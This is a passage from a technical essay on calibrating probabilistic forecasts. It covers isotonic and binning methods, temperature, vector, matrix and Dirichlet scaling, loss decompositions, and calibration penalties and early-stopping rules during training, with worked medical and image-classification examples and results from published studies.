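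Toccaceli's prediction intervals were narrower than those of several competitors, with coverage close to the target. Part of the advantage comes from using all the data both to choose the bins and to calibrate. But the outcomes then influence the bin boundaries, which mildly violates the exchangeability assumption behind the guarantee. The violation matters less when the bins are large.

### Replacing bins with an order

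Allen and colleagues' second method uses isotonic distributional regression (IDR), which doesn't require choosing bins in advance. IDR takes a number that should increase with the outcome, such as the predicted length of stay. For each threshold, it estimates the share of outcomes below the threshold, requiring that this share never rise as the prediction rises. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes isotonic calibration as a kind of binning that sets the bins from the data and has nothing to tune. To get a band for a new patient, the hospital fits IDR twice, once as if the patient's stay were shorter than any in the data and once as if it were longer than any.

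This band contains a distribution that has isotonic calibration, a property somewhat weaker than distribution calibration. Isotonic calibration still implies the stricter quantile and threshold conditions, which apply among cases that share a forecast quantile or a forecast probability. The guarantee holds even if longer predicted stays don't go with longer actual stays.

The height of the band depends on the amount of similar data. Allen and colleagues prove that the band's expected height at any threshold is at most $14n^{-1/6}$ for $n$ calibration cases. This bound is below 1, the greatest possible height, only when $n$ exceeds about 7.5 million, so it shows that the band eventually shrinks but isn't useful at ordinary sample sizes. The bands are much narrower in practice. In a study of 18 Swiss intensive care units, most bands had a height close to zero, although 54 of the 77,312 test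 patients got a band of height 1, which is uninformative at some lengths of stay.

The study used a linear regression to predict each patient's length of stay and compared several ways of turning the prediction into intervals. An older conformal method, which guarantees only the pooled condition, had the right coverage overall, but its intervals contained the outcome too often for patients with short predicted stays and too rarely for those with long ones. Binning and IDR had roughly the right coverage across predicted stays, and clearly better scores. Conformalized quantile regression, a popular method for producing intervals directly, scored almost the same but lacks their conditional guarantees.

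On temperature forecasts for 35 European weather stations, binning and IDR did no better than the older method. The spread of the outcomes hardly changed with the forecast temperature, so the same correction worked for every forecast.

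## Recalibrating class probabilities after training

When the outcome is one of $k$ classes, a forecast is a list of $k$ probabilities, and recalibration is a map $R$ from one such list to another. The ideal map replaces each forecast $F$ with $C$, the outcome frequencies among the cases that received $F$. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues call this map the canonical calibration function in *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019). A forecaster is distribution calibrated exactly when the canonical function leaves all of its forecasts unchanged.

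Suppose $R$ never turns two different forecasts into the same one. Anyone who sees $R(F)$ can then work out $F$, so the outcomes that follow $R(F)$ still have frequencies $C$, and the new forecasts are distribution calibrated only if $R(F) = C$ every time. (A map that merges forecasts can be calibrated without matching $C$, as when it issues the base rate to everyone, but it usually loses refinement.)

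Most methods search a limited family of maps for the one with the lowest log loss on the calibration set. If the family contains the canonical function, the selected map approaches it as the calibration set grows, by the same density-estimation argument as for real-valued outcomes. If the family doesn't contain it, the forecasts can stay miscalibrated however much data there is.

### Temperature, vector and matrix scaling

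The standard families work with $z$, the list of log probabilities. The softmax function exponentiates every entry of a list and divides each result by their sum.

| Family | New forecast | Parameters | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | softmax($z/T$) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | softmax($a \odot z + b$) | $2k$ | 20 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration | softmax($Wz + b$) | $k^2 + k$ | 110 | 1,001,000 |

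In vector scaling, each class has its own multiplier and intercept. In the last row, $W$ is a full $k \times k$ matrix, so the probability of one class can affect the new probability of another.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the three scaling methods for neural networks, and *Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) added Dirichlet calibration. Matrix scaling originally used a network's raw scores, called logits, in place of $z$. Dirichlet calibration needs only the probabilities, so it works with any classifier. Logits carry slightly more information, but Kull and colleagues found that using them improved log loss by less than 1 percent on average.

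Temperature scaling raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a lesion's forecast is 0.6 for melanoma, 0.3 for a mole and 0.1 for a benign keratosis. With $T = 2$, the square roots are 0.775, 0.548 and 0.316, which rescale to a less confident forecast of 0.473, 0.334 and 0.193. A temperature below 1 makes the forecast more confident.

This is the right correction for a model that is overconfident in the same way about every class. But suppose the model tends to mistake keratoses for melanomas, and the actual frequencies among cases with this forecast are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. No temperature produces these frequencies, because a mole remains more probable than a keratosis at every value of $T$.

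A full matrix can produce them. Suppose $W$ has ones on its diagonal, a 1 in the keratosis row and melanoma column, and zeros elsewhere, and the keratosis intercept is $\ln 5$. This multiplies the keratosis probability by five times the melanoma probability before rescaling.

| | Melanoma | Mole | Keratosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Temperature scaling, $T = 2$ | 0.473 | 0.334 | 0.193 |
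| Matrix map | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The correction also depends on the forecast. If the model had issued 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the factor would be 5 × 0.2 = 1 and the forecast would not change. An intercept alone could produce the last row of the table by multiplying the keratosis probability by 3, but it would also raise the keratosis probability in this other forecast from 0.1 to 0.25.

### Errors that only a full matrix can repair

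Under vector scaling, the ratio between two new probabilities depends only on the old probabilities of those two classes. Vector scaling therefore cannot repair the earlier four-class counterexample, which was class-wise calibrated but not distribution calibrated. Forecasts A and D both give classes 2 and 3 a probability of 0.2 each, but class 3 is four times as common as class 2 after forecast A and equally common after forecast D.

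In fact, vector scaling fitted with enough data leaves any class-wise calibrated forecaster as it is. At the map that changes nothing, the slope of the average log loss with respect to the multiplier for class $y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln f(y)\,\bigl(f(y) - \mathbf{1}\{Y=y\}\bigr)\bigr],$$

which is zero if the cases with a given $f(y)$ belong to class $y$ with that frequency. The slopes for the intercepts are zero too, and log loss is convex in these parameters, so no other setting does better. One-versus-rest methods, which recalibrate the probability of each class separately and then rescale, have nothing to correct either.

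A full matrix repairs the counterexample completely. With no intercepts and every entry of $W$ equal to 0 or 2, the new probabilities of classes 1 to 4 can be proportional to

$$f(1)^2f(4)^2,\quad f(2)^2f(3)^2,\quad f(1)^2f(3)^2,\quad f(2)^2f(4)^2.$$

For forecast A, which is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), these products are 0.0064, 0.0016, 0.0064 and 0.0016. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, which are the actual frequencies. The same formula gives the correct frequencies for B, C and D.

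No matrix can calibrate some other forecasters. In an example from Vaicenavicius and colleagues, the same class frequencies follow the forecasts (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), so a correct map must give both the same output. From the first forecast to the second, $\ln f(1)$ rises and $\ln f(2)$ falls by the same amount. If that change doesn't affect the output of a map that is linear in the logarithms, a larger change of the same kind doesn't either. The map must therefore also give (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) the same output, even though class 1 never occurs after one of them and occurs 70 percent of the time after the other.

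Kull and colleagues derived their family from a case in which it does contain the canonical function. Suppose that among the cases of class $j$, the forecasts follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities, whose density is proportional to $\prod_i f(i)^{\alpha_{ji}-1}$. If $\pi_j$ is the overall frequency of class $j$ and $B_j$ normalizes its density, Bayes' rule gives

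$$\ln \Pr(Y = j \mid F) = \sum_i (\alpha_{ji}-1)\ln f(i) + \ln\frac{\pi_j}{B_j} + \text{constant},$$

where the constant is the same for every class. This is softmax($Wz+b$) with $w_{ji} = \alpha_{ji}-1$ and $b_j = \ln(\pi_j/B_j)$. For two classes, the family reduces to the three-parameter curves that GP-Beta uses.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, work out another case, in which the inputs of each class are normally distributed and the classifier is a softmax regression. Matrix scaling is enough if all classes have the same covariance. Otherwise the canonical function also has quadratic terms, and a family that includes them has $k^3+k^2+k$ parameters for $k$ classes, or 1,110 for ten. Berta and colleagues consider that too many to fit, so they leave out the quadratic terms.

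### Fitting a large map to a small calibration set

The first experiments favoured the simplest map, temperature scaling. In the 2017 paper, it reduced one network's binned calibration error from 16.5 to 1.3 percent on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Vector scaling did about as well, but matrix scaling, with 10,100 parameters to fit on only 5,000 images, raised the error to 25.5 percent. The paper concluded that the miscalibration of neural networks is essentially low-dimensional.

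That error, however, concerned only the top class. Kull and colleagues examined a network for CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, after temperature scaling. A test at the 1 percent level did not reject confidence calibration. But the probabilities for one class erred in the same direction in every bin, and those for another class systematically erred in the opposite direction. A test of class-wise calibration gave a p-value below 0.0001 after temperature scaling and 0.016 after Dirichlet calibration.

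To control overfitting, Kull and colleagues add two penalties to the log loss:

$$\text{average log loss} + \frac{\lambda}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\ne j} w_{ij}^2 + \frac{\mu}{k}\sum_j b_j^2.$$

The diagonal of $W$ is not penalized, so each class can have its own temperature. Off-diagonal entries, which let one class's score affect another's, move away from zero only if this improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. Cross-validation on the calibration set chooses $\lambda$ and $\mu$. Across 14 networks, matrix scaling with these penalties had the best average rank on log loss. Setting the fitted off-diagonal entries to zero made almost no difference for six of the networks but significantly worsened the other eight. Many networks therefore have errors that link pairs of classes.

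*Structured Matrix Scaling* makes the penalties depend on the amount of data. It first applies temperature scaling, then fits corrections to the diagonal, the off-diagonal entries and the intercepts, with a separate penalty for each group. For ten classes and 500 calibration cases, with the method's exponents and constants set to 1, the penalty weight is 0.02 for the diagonal and 0.18 for the off-diagonal entries. With 50,000 cases, both weights are a hundred times smaller. The method so stays close to temperature scaling when data are scarce and approaches matrix scaling as the data increase.

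Berta and colleagues tested it on 1,365 combinations of model, data set and split, all with tabular data:

| Method | Average change in test log loss |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.0148 |
| Vector scaling, no penalty | −0.0053 |
| Vector scaling, structured penalty | −0.0174 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | +0.0642 |
| Dirichlet calibration, fixed penalty | −0.0089 |
| Matrix scaling, structured penalty | −0.0210 |

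Dirichlet calibration probably works better than this result suggests. Its inventors recommend tuning the penalties for every data set, but Berta and colleagues used one default value because tuning was too slow for so many experiments. On one CIFAR-100 network, Dirichlet calibration with the default penalty raised the log loss by 1.08, whereas Kull and colleagues had lowered it by 0.96 with tuned penalties. The software also affects the results. The original temperature-scaling code raised the average log loss by 0.028 because of a convergence problem, which its developers have since fixed.

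In May 2026, a larger comparison, *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), ranked dozens of methods by the change in Brier score across nearly 2,000 classification experiments. Recalibration can't improve refinement, so any improvement in the score must come from better calibration of the whole list of class probabilities. Structured matrix scaling ranked first on average among the multiclass methods, while unpenalized matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration with default settings barely beat temperature scaling. With only three classes, a good one-versus-rest method did slightly better than structured matrix scaling.

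The same researchers produced the winning method and the benchmark, although they have published the code and the predictions. The method's lead can also be small in absolute terms. On CIFAR-10, it lowered log loss by 0.002 to 0.010 more than temperature scaling did for four networks, and by 0.057 more for LeNet-5, a much older design. These scores show that the resulting forecasts are closer to distribution calibration than before, but not that they have achieved it.

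*CalArena* left the matrix methods out of its ImageNet tests because fitting a million parameters for 1,000 classes was too slow. The best of the methods tested on ImageNet was ensemble temperature scaling, which averages the original forecast, the temperature-scaled forecast and equal probabilities for all classes, using fitted weights. It is even less able than vector scaling to correct errors in particular classes.

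### Neural recalibrators

A neural network can approximate maps that no matrix can express. Kuleshov and Deshpande, whose method for real-valued outcomes appeared in the previous section, use a network for classes too. It takes the list of probabilities, passes it through two layers of 20 units and returns a new list. They train it on log loss. For ten classes it has roughly 850 parameters, not counting some extra connections between layers, and they fitted it on at most 500 held-out images.

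They compared it with a softmax regression on three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10.

| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error before | 0.317 | 0.598 | 0.585 |
| After softmax regression | 0.221 | 0.328 | 0.223 |
| After neural recalibration | 0.103 | 0.267 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy before | 99.5% | 95.1% | 91.8% |
| Accuracy after neural recalibration | 99.5% | 95.1% | 91.6% |

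The neural recalibrator had the lowest error on all three, with almost no change in accuracy. However, this error is the squared error that Kuleshov and colleagues used to check quantile calibration, and it does not measure distribution calibration. Quantile calibration pools all the cases and needs ordered outcomes, but classes such as "cat" and "lorry" have no order. Applied literally, the error would penalize even a perfect classifier, for which $F(Y)$ always equals 1 instead of being spread evenly between 0 and 1. Kuleshov and Deshpande must have adapted it, but they don't describe how. A log loss or Brier score for the same experiment would have been more informative.

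They report no significant overfitting and credit this to quantile regression, but the classifiers' recalibrator was trained on log loss instead. The *CalArena* results give more reason for caution about flexible maps. Three popular tree-based learners generally did worse than dedicated calibration methods, even though only the tree-based learners used cross-validation to decide when to stop training. A kernel method that estimates $C$ directly by averaging the outcomes of calibration cases with similar forecasts did worse than no recalibration on 520 experiments with tabular data.

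### Language models' answer probabilities

A language model answering a multiple-choice question gives a probability to every option, and the same maps can recalibrate these probabilities. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies matrix scaling to three versions of a model on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions. With four options, matrix scaling has only 20 parameters, and the researchers fitted them on 200 questions with a penalty that pulls $W$ towards the identity matrix. Binned calibration error fell by 40 to 64 percent, and accuracy rose by 1.5 to 3.0 percentage points. Temperature scaling could not have raised accuracy, because it never changes the top answer.

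*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) compares a single adjustment for all options with a separate multiplier and shift for each. On questions unlike those used for fitting, the separate adjustments gave Mistral-7B a lower class-wise error than the single one (0.088 versus 0.162), but also lower accuracy (51.6 versus 59.9 percent). The canonical function can't lower accuracy, because its top answer is always the most common one among cases with that forecast. The eight-point drop therefore suggests that the separate adjustments were still far from distribution calibration, despite their lower class-wise error.

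Recalibration is harder for free text because the classes are all the possible next tokens (words or parts of words). A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need a matrix with 2.5 billion entries. *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) makes a Dirichlet map practical by restricting it to the most likely tokens. However, the method is designed to match a small model's probabilities to those of a larger model, which speeds up text generation but leaves the forecasts only as well calibrated as the larger model's.

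## Calibration, accuracy and training objectives

In the experiments described so far, recalibration improved the average score of some models and worsened that of others. Distribution calibration would not reduce accuracy under any proper scoring rule if calibration data were unlimited. But a seller can usually spare only a few hundred or a few thousand cases, and recalibrating on so few can reduce accuracy considerably. This is one reason some researchers try to build calibration into training.

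### Three sources of loss

The refinement term of the score decomposition consists of the grouping loss, which comes from merging cases that the input could have told apart, and a loss that no forecaster can avoid. To separate them, let $T$ be the outcome distribution given the input, which is what an individually calibrated forecaster would issue. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[S(F,Y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[S(F,C)-S(C,C)]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[S(C,T)-S(T,T)]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[S(T,T)]}_{\text{unavoidable loss}}.$$

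Among the cases that share a forecast, the average of $T$ is $C$. The expected score of issuing $C$ is therefore the same whether we compute it from $T$ or from $C$, and the last two terms add up to the refinement term.

Take the skin lesions again, where the sorted forecaster's 0.5 group mixes irregular lesions, 90 percent of them malignant, with smooth ones, 10 percent of them malignant. Suppose that all the other lesions have a true risk of 0.05, and add a forecaster that looks at the border but exaggerates, issuing 0.98 for the irregular lesions in the group and 0.02 for the smooth ones. The Brier scores split as follows:

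| Forecaster | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Unavoidable loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0 | 0.098 | 0.062 | 0.160 |
| Sorted | 0 | 0.053 | 0.062 | 0.115 |
| Overconfident | 0.030 | 0.053 | 0.062 | 0.145 |
| Looks at the border, exaggerates | 0.002 | 0 | 0.062 | 0.064 |

The last forecaster has by far the best score, even though it is miscalibrated. Relabelling its forecasts would remove the remaining 0.002, but relabelling the sorted forecaster's output could not remove its 0.053, because that output does not include the border.

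For neural networks, calibration loss and grouping loss are harder to separate than the table suggests. Berta and colleagues prove that a network has no grouping loss if it never gives two inputs the same forecast. Formally, all of its avoidable loss is then calibration loss, but removing it would require a separate correction for every input. In practice, calibration loss means the loss that a fairly simple map applied to the forecasts can remove.

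(The grouping loss in Kuleshov and Deshpande's calibration argument was narrower, because it left out the cases that the original model had already merged.)

### What recalibration does to accuracy

Ideal recalibration replaces each forecast $F$ with $C$. This removes the calibration loss and doesn't change the other two terms, so no proper score gets worse.

Kuleshov and Deshpande extend the argument to a recalibrator $R$ that someone has fitted to $m$ calibration cases:

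$$\mathbb{E}[S(R(F),Y)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[S(C,Y)] + \delta_m \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[S(F,Y)] + \delta_m.$$

Here $\delta_m$ is an error term that shrinks as the calibration set grows. The first inequality is an assumption that $R$ learns the distribution of outcomes given the forecast to within $\delta_m$. The second holds because $C$ is the best relabelling of the forecasts, and leaving them unchanged is also a relabelling. The recalibrated model is therefore at most $\delta_m$ worse than the original.

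The result concerns the score and does not protect sharpness, which Kuleshov and Deshpande expect to get worse. Recalibrating the overconfident forecaster turns 0.8 into 0.5, which is a vaguer forecast. If its forecasts were true, its Brier score would be 0.085, but it actually scores 0.145. After recalibration the computed and actual scores are both 0.115. The lost sharpness was false precision, and losing it can help. A clinic that loses 3 by treating a benign lesion and 2 by leaving a malignant one untreated should treat only above 0.6. With forecasts of 0.8 it treats the whole group and loses 1.5 per patient. With forecasts of 0.5 it waits and loses 1.0. (An underconfident model would become sharper.)

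Suppose a recalibrator replaces a forecast $p$ with the frequency of the event among the $m$ calibration cases that received that forecast. If the true frequency is $c$, random error in the estimate adds $c(1-c)/m$ to the expected Brier score, while removing the old error subtracts $(p-c)^2$. With $c = 0.5$, recalibration helps only if the forecast was off by more than 0.11 when there are 20 cases, or 0.02 when there are 500. Recalibration is therefore least likely to help a model that is already well calibrated and issues many different forecasts, because there is little error to remove and there are few cases from which to estimate each correction.

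### When distribution recalibration made decisions worse

Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) found this kind of harm in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*. They predicted patients' length of stay from laboratory values at admission, using the hospital records in the MIMIC-III database. They also predicted household wealth from satellite images and tested four UCI regression data sets. For each task, they trained one neural network to predict normal distributions and another to predict mixtures of a normal and a Laplace distribution, which can take more varied shapes. They compared each network with versions recalibrated for quantile calibration (which they call average calibration), threshold calibration and distribution calibration.

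Each simulated decision-maker chose between two actions, and its loss depended only on the action and whether the outcome fell below a cutoff. For example, a hospital might schedule a new patient for a bed if the current patient is likely to leave in time. It loses $10c$ if it schedules someone and the current patient stays, and $10(1-c)$ if it schedules nobody and the bed becomes free. The best response is to schedule the new patient if the forecast probability that the current patient leaves in time exceeds $c$. Combining fifty cutoffs with fifty values of $c$ gave 2,500 decision-makers. For each one, the researchers measured the actual loss from the best response and the loss-estimation gap averaged over a range of decision rules.

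With normal forecasts, distribution recalibration reduced the loss-estimation gap on the hospital data and on a protein data set, as the theory predicts. Threshold recalibration reduced it more, and quantile recalibration did not consistently reduce it. Actual losses stayed about the same or fell under all three methods.

Distribution recalibration increased both the gap and the actual loss for the mixtures. The same pattern appeared on the crime, energy and wealth data. Before recalibration, the mixtures had a smaller gap and a lower loss than the normal forecasts, so distribution recalibration harmed the more accurate of the two models. Threshold recalibration reduced the gap for the mixtures too, with comparable or lower losses.

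Sahoo and colleagues suggest that the recalibration data contained too few cases with similar forecast parameters, so the fitted correction did not carry over to new cases. The parameter counts support this hypothesis. A normal distribution has two parameters, and a mixture of one normal and one Laplace distribution generally has five. Dividing each parameter's range into ten gives 100 cells for the normal distribution and 100,000 for the mixture. The mixtures also started with less error for recalibration to remove.

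A distribution calibrated forecaster would have had no gap, so the experiment shows that the recalibration failed to produce distribution calibration, not that distribution calibration is harmful. Recalibration doesn't fail this way for every flexible forecaster, since Kuleshov and Deshpande's method never raised the pinball loss of deep ensembles. But someone who recalibrates a model should compare the scores of the original and recalibrated forecasts on cases that neither model has seen, and keep the original forecasts if they score better.

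### Why minimizing log loss may not calibrate a model

Log loss is strictly proper, so the forecaster with the lowest possible log loss issues the true probabilities and is calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that training on log loss does not always produce a calibrated model, because training searches only a limited family of forecasters. The user guide for scikit-learn, a popular software library, nevertheless says roughly that logistic regression is calibrated because it is trained on log loss.

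Their counterexample has one input $x$ and two equally common classes. In class 0, $x$ is uniform between −3 and 1, and in class 1 it is uniform between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression fits a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps. With unlimited data, the curve with the lowest log loss is about $1/(1+e^{-1.45x})$. It gives a probability of 0.79 at $x = 0.9$, where class 1 occurs half the time, and 0.83 at $x = 1.1$, where class 1 always occurs.

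The family also contains a perfectly calibrated forecaster, which always forecasts 0.5. Its log loss is 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the fitted curve and 0.35 for the true probabilities, so training does not select it. The fitted curve gives each value of $x$ its own forecast, so its grouping loss is zero and the whole difference between 0.42 and 0.35 is calibration loss. This miscalibration is worth accepting because the fitted curve has much better refinement than the constant forecast.

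Kuleshov and Deshpande likewise argue that trained models are rarely calibrated because they can't minimize the loss perfectly, so training makes a tradeoff between the parts of the loss. They also attribute miscalibration to the approximations that Bayesian models use to compute their uncertainty.

### When it does

A forecaster is calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its forecasts would lower a strictly proper score. Błasiok and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no outcomes, and Berta and colleagues prove it for any number of classes, where the condition is equivalent to distribution calibration. A calibrated model can still be far from the best possible one. For example, a decision tree assigns one forecast to each leaf, and relabelling the leaves gives another tree of the same size. If training has found the best labels for the population, the tree is calibrated even if its splits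 are crude.

A neural network can't apply arbitrary relabellings, but it can apply smooth ones by adding a few layers. Błasiok and colleagues therefore consider adjustments $\eta(p)$ to the forecast probability $p$ that lie between −1 and 1 and never change faster than $p$ does. They define the smooth calibration error as

$$s = \max_\eta \; \mathbb{E}[(Y-p)\,\eta(p)],$$

and let $g$ be the largest reduction in the Brier score that such an adjustment can achieve. Then

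$$s^2 \le g \le 2s.$$

The lower bound follows from adding $s\,\eta(p)$ to each forecast, where $\eta$ is the adjustment that attains the maximum. This changes the Brier score by $-2s^2 + s^2\,\mathbb{E}[\eta(p)^2]$, a reduction of at least $s^2$. For example, if no smooth adjustment can lower the Brier score by more than 0.0004, then $s$ is at most 0.02. A similar result holds for log loss, with adjustments to the log odds instead of the probabilities.

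Suppose training minimizes the Brier score plus $\lambda$ times a measure of the model's complexity, such as its depth, and a smooth adjustment adds at most one unit of complexity. Let $g$ be the most that such an adjustment can lower the trained model's Brier score. Then $g \le \lambda$, since otherwise adding the adjustment would have lowered the objective. Logistic regression lacks this guarantee because its log odds must be linear in the inputs. Błasiok and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training of deep networks also keeps $g$ small, because it would already have made any simple adjustment that easily lowered the loss.

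The argument concerns the loss on new cases, while training lowers the loss on cases the model has already seen. This could explain why the calibration of neural networks has varied so much over the years. Image classifiers of the mid-2010s fitted small training sets almost perfectly, and their training loss was a poor guide to their test loss. Models that see a huge data set only once have nearly the same loss on training and test data, and are often well calibrated. Berta and colleagues note that fine-tuning, which usually goes over a smaller data set several times, can destroy this calibration.

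A low smooth calibration error is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it is closely related to the distance from calibration, which is very small for the forecasts of 0.749 and 0.751 in the earlier example. The bounds also apply only to yes-or-no outcomes.

### Adding a calibration penalty to the loss

Marx and colleagues add a penalty for miscalibration to the training objective. The penalty is an estimate of the kernel measure used in the calibration tests described earlier. For each case $i$ in a batch of $n$, draw an imaginary outcome $\hat y_i$ from the forecast and choose a variable $Z_i$ on which to condition. The model then minimizes

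$$\sum_{i} -\ln f_i(y_i) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\kappa(Z_i,Z_j)\,\bigl[g(y_i,y_j)-g(\hat y_i,y_j)-g(y_i,\hat y_j)+g(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\bigr],$$

where $f_i$ is the forecast's density or class probability, $g$ is now a kernel that measures the similarity of two outcomes, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

With suitable kernels, the population value of the second term is zero only if $Y$ and $\hat Y$ have the same distribution given $Z$. If $Z$ is the forecast, this is distribution calibration, because $\hat Y$ follows the forecast by construction. Conditioning on the input instead gives individual calibration. The log loss is still necessary, because a forecaster that always predicts the base rate also makes the distribution calibration penalty zero.

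Training requires computing how the penalty changes with the model's parameters. For a normal forecast, the method draws a standard normal number $\varepsilon$ and sets $\hat y = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, so the imaginary outcome varies smoothly with the forecast mean and standard deviation. For classification, it replaces the random draws with an exact sum over the possible outcomes. Marx and colleagues found that batches of 64 cases, which contain 2,016 pairs, were large enough in practice. The penalty made each pass through the training data take 1.2 to 1.3 times as long.

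They tested it on five regression and five classification tasks with tabular data, training each final model with 50 random seeds. The regression models predicted normal distributions. Each table cell gives the log loss followed by the quantile calibration error. "Recalibrated" means that they fitted a single quantile curve to validation data.

| Data | Log loss only | Log loss only, recalibrated | With penalty | With penalty, recalibrated |
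|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | −0.716 / 0.220 | −0.387 / 0.154 | −0.778 / 0.164 | −0.660 / 0.105 |
| Blog | 0.997 / 0.402 | 0.624 / 0.053 | 0.957 / 0.302 | 0.945 / 0.042 |
| Medical expenditure | 1.535 / 0.078 | 1.808 / 0.059 | 1.532 / 0.059 | 1.780 / 0.045 |
| Superconductivity | 3.375 / 0.062 | 3.707 / 0.066 | 3.269 / 0.042 | 3.643 / 0.050 |
| Facebook comments | 0.634 / 0.334 | 0.734 / 0.063 | 0.605 / 0.258 | 0.639 / 0.054 |

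The penalty lowered both numbers on all five data sets, though sometimes only slightly. It left large calibration errors on the blog and Facebook data, and recalibration reduced them far more. But recalibration raised the log loss on every data set except the blog one, with or without the penalty. This doesn't contradict the accuracy guarantee, which assumes a recalibrator that comes close to the best possible score. A stepped quantile curve fitted to pooled cases has a different objective and can produce jagged densities that score poorly on log loss.

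The penalty lowered the plain model's expected calibration error on all five classification tasks, and the error was still lower with the penalty after both models were temperature-scaled. Accuracy also rose, mostly by less than one percentage point. The largest gain, from 55.9 to 61.5 percent, was on a heart-disease data set with about 184 patients in the test set, so it amounts to roughly ten more patients classified correctly.

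These experiments provide little evidence about distribution calibration. In the regression tasks, the penalty conditioned on the input rather than the forecast, and none of the published measures checks whether outcomes follow the full forecast distribution among cases that received the same forecast. The theory yields a version of the penalty that targets distribution calibration, but the results in the table do not test it.

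A low penalty in training does not guarantee calibration on new cases either, as Marx and colleagues point out. Suppose a network has memorized its training data and gives every correct class a probability of nearly 1. The real and imaginary outcomes then almost always agree, so the penalty and the log loss are both close to zero. On new cases the network may issue equally confident forecasts but be right only 90 percent of the time. The size of the penalty also depends on the kernels, so even its value on new data does not show how well calibrated the model is in absolute terms. Marx and colleagues recommend using the penalty together with recalibration.

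A penalty can also target one decision. When the researchers replaced the general-purpose outcome kernel with one that depends only on which side of a cutoff an outcome falls, the error in the computed loss for that decision fell on all five regression data sets. The log loss rose on three of them and fell on two.

### Refining first and calibrating afterwards

The opposite approach is to ignore calibration during training. Berta and colleagues start from a common stopping rule, which is to keep the version of the model with the lowest loss on validation data. Calibration loss is one part of that loss, and it often reaches its minimum at a different time from the rest. Late in training, a network may still be getting better at telling the classes apart while becoming overconfident on new cases.

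Suppose the validation loss splits as follows at two points in training (the numbers are invented):

| | Calibration loss | Refinement term | Total | After ideal recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 40 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Epoch 80 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The usual rule keeps the model from epoch 40. But if the seller is going to recalibrate the model anyway, the one from epoch 80 is better, because recalibration can remove its calibration loss but can't give the epoch 40 model the same refinement.

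The method estimates the refinement term, which cannot be observed directly, by fitting a temperature to the validation set after every epoch and recording the validation loss after scaling. It keeps the epoch with the lowest scaled loss and applies temperature scaling to the final model. Ranjan and colleagues had reported in 2024 that choosing the epoch this way improves image classifiers and instruction-tuned language models. Berta and colleagues explained the improvement in terms of refinement and provided a faster way to fit the temperature.

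Their theoretical model has two equally common classes whose inputs are normally distributed with the same covariance, and a logistic regression that separates them. The true log odds given the forecast are then a fixed multiple of the forecast log odds, so temperature scaling removes all the calibration loss and leaves the refinement term unchanged. They find that the calibration and refinement terms generally reach their minimums at different regularization strengths. Choosing the strength by refinement lowers the final log loss by 2 percent in one example and by up to 25 percent in others. Refinement sometimes favours shorter training. If a few informative features are hidden among many useless ones, the refinement term reaches its minimum before the calibration term, and the usual rule stops training too late.

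The experiments covered two kinds of image network on three data sets, with ten runs each, and three kinds of model on 196 tabular data sets. For the image networks, temperature scaling clearly lowered the test log loss of models chosen by validation loss, and choosing the epoch by scaled loss lowered it further. Choosing by validation accuracy gave less consistent results. On the 65 tabular data sets with at least 10,000 cases, the new rule usually helped. Results were noisier on smaller or easier data sets, and the researchers warn that the estimate can overfit a small validation set.

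Scaling by a single temperature only approximates ideal recalibration. If a network confuses particular pairs of classes, the loss after temperature scaling still contains calibration loss that only a more flexible map could remove. The rule may then choose the wrong epoch, and the final model will not be distribution calibrated. Structured matrix scaling could replace temperature scaling in the last step, and even during training, but each additional parameter makes it easier to overfit the validation set.

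The decomposition favours refining first and calibrating afterwards over adding a calibration penalty to training. A penalty trades some of the model's fit to the data for calibration that a later step might provide without that loss, and it adds a weight and kernels to tune. This argument depends on the later step working. It is strong for a classifier with a few classes and thousands of held-out cases, but weaker when forecasts are whole distributions with many parameters, as Sahoo and colleagues' mixtures show, or when there are hardly any cases to hold out.

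Neither paper compares the two approaches directly, so the evidence doesn't settle the matter. In the regression experiments by Marx and colleagues, models trained with a penalty still had a lower log loss after recalibration than those trained without one on four of the five data sets, so the penalty seems to have improved more than calibration. But they stopped training according to validation loss, a rule that Berta and colleagues criticize, and a plain model stopped at its best refinement might have closed some of the gap. A developer can also combine the methods by training with a penalty, choosing the epoch with the lowest loss after recalibration, and recalibrating at the end. For a classifier with plenty of validation data, I expect the penalty to add little.

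## Guarantees for a limited set of decisions

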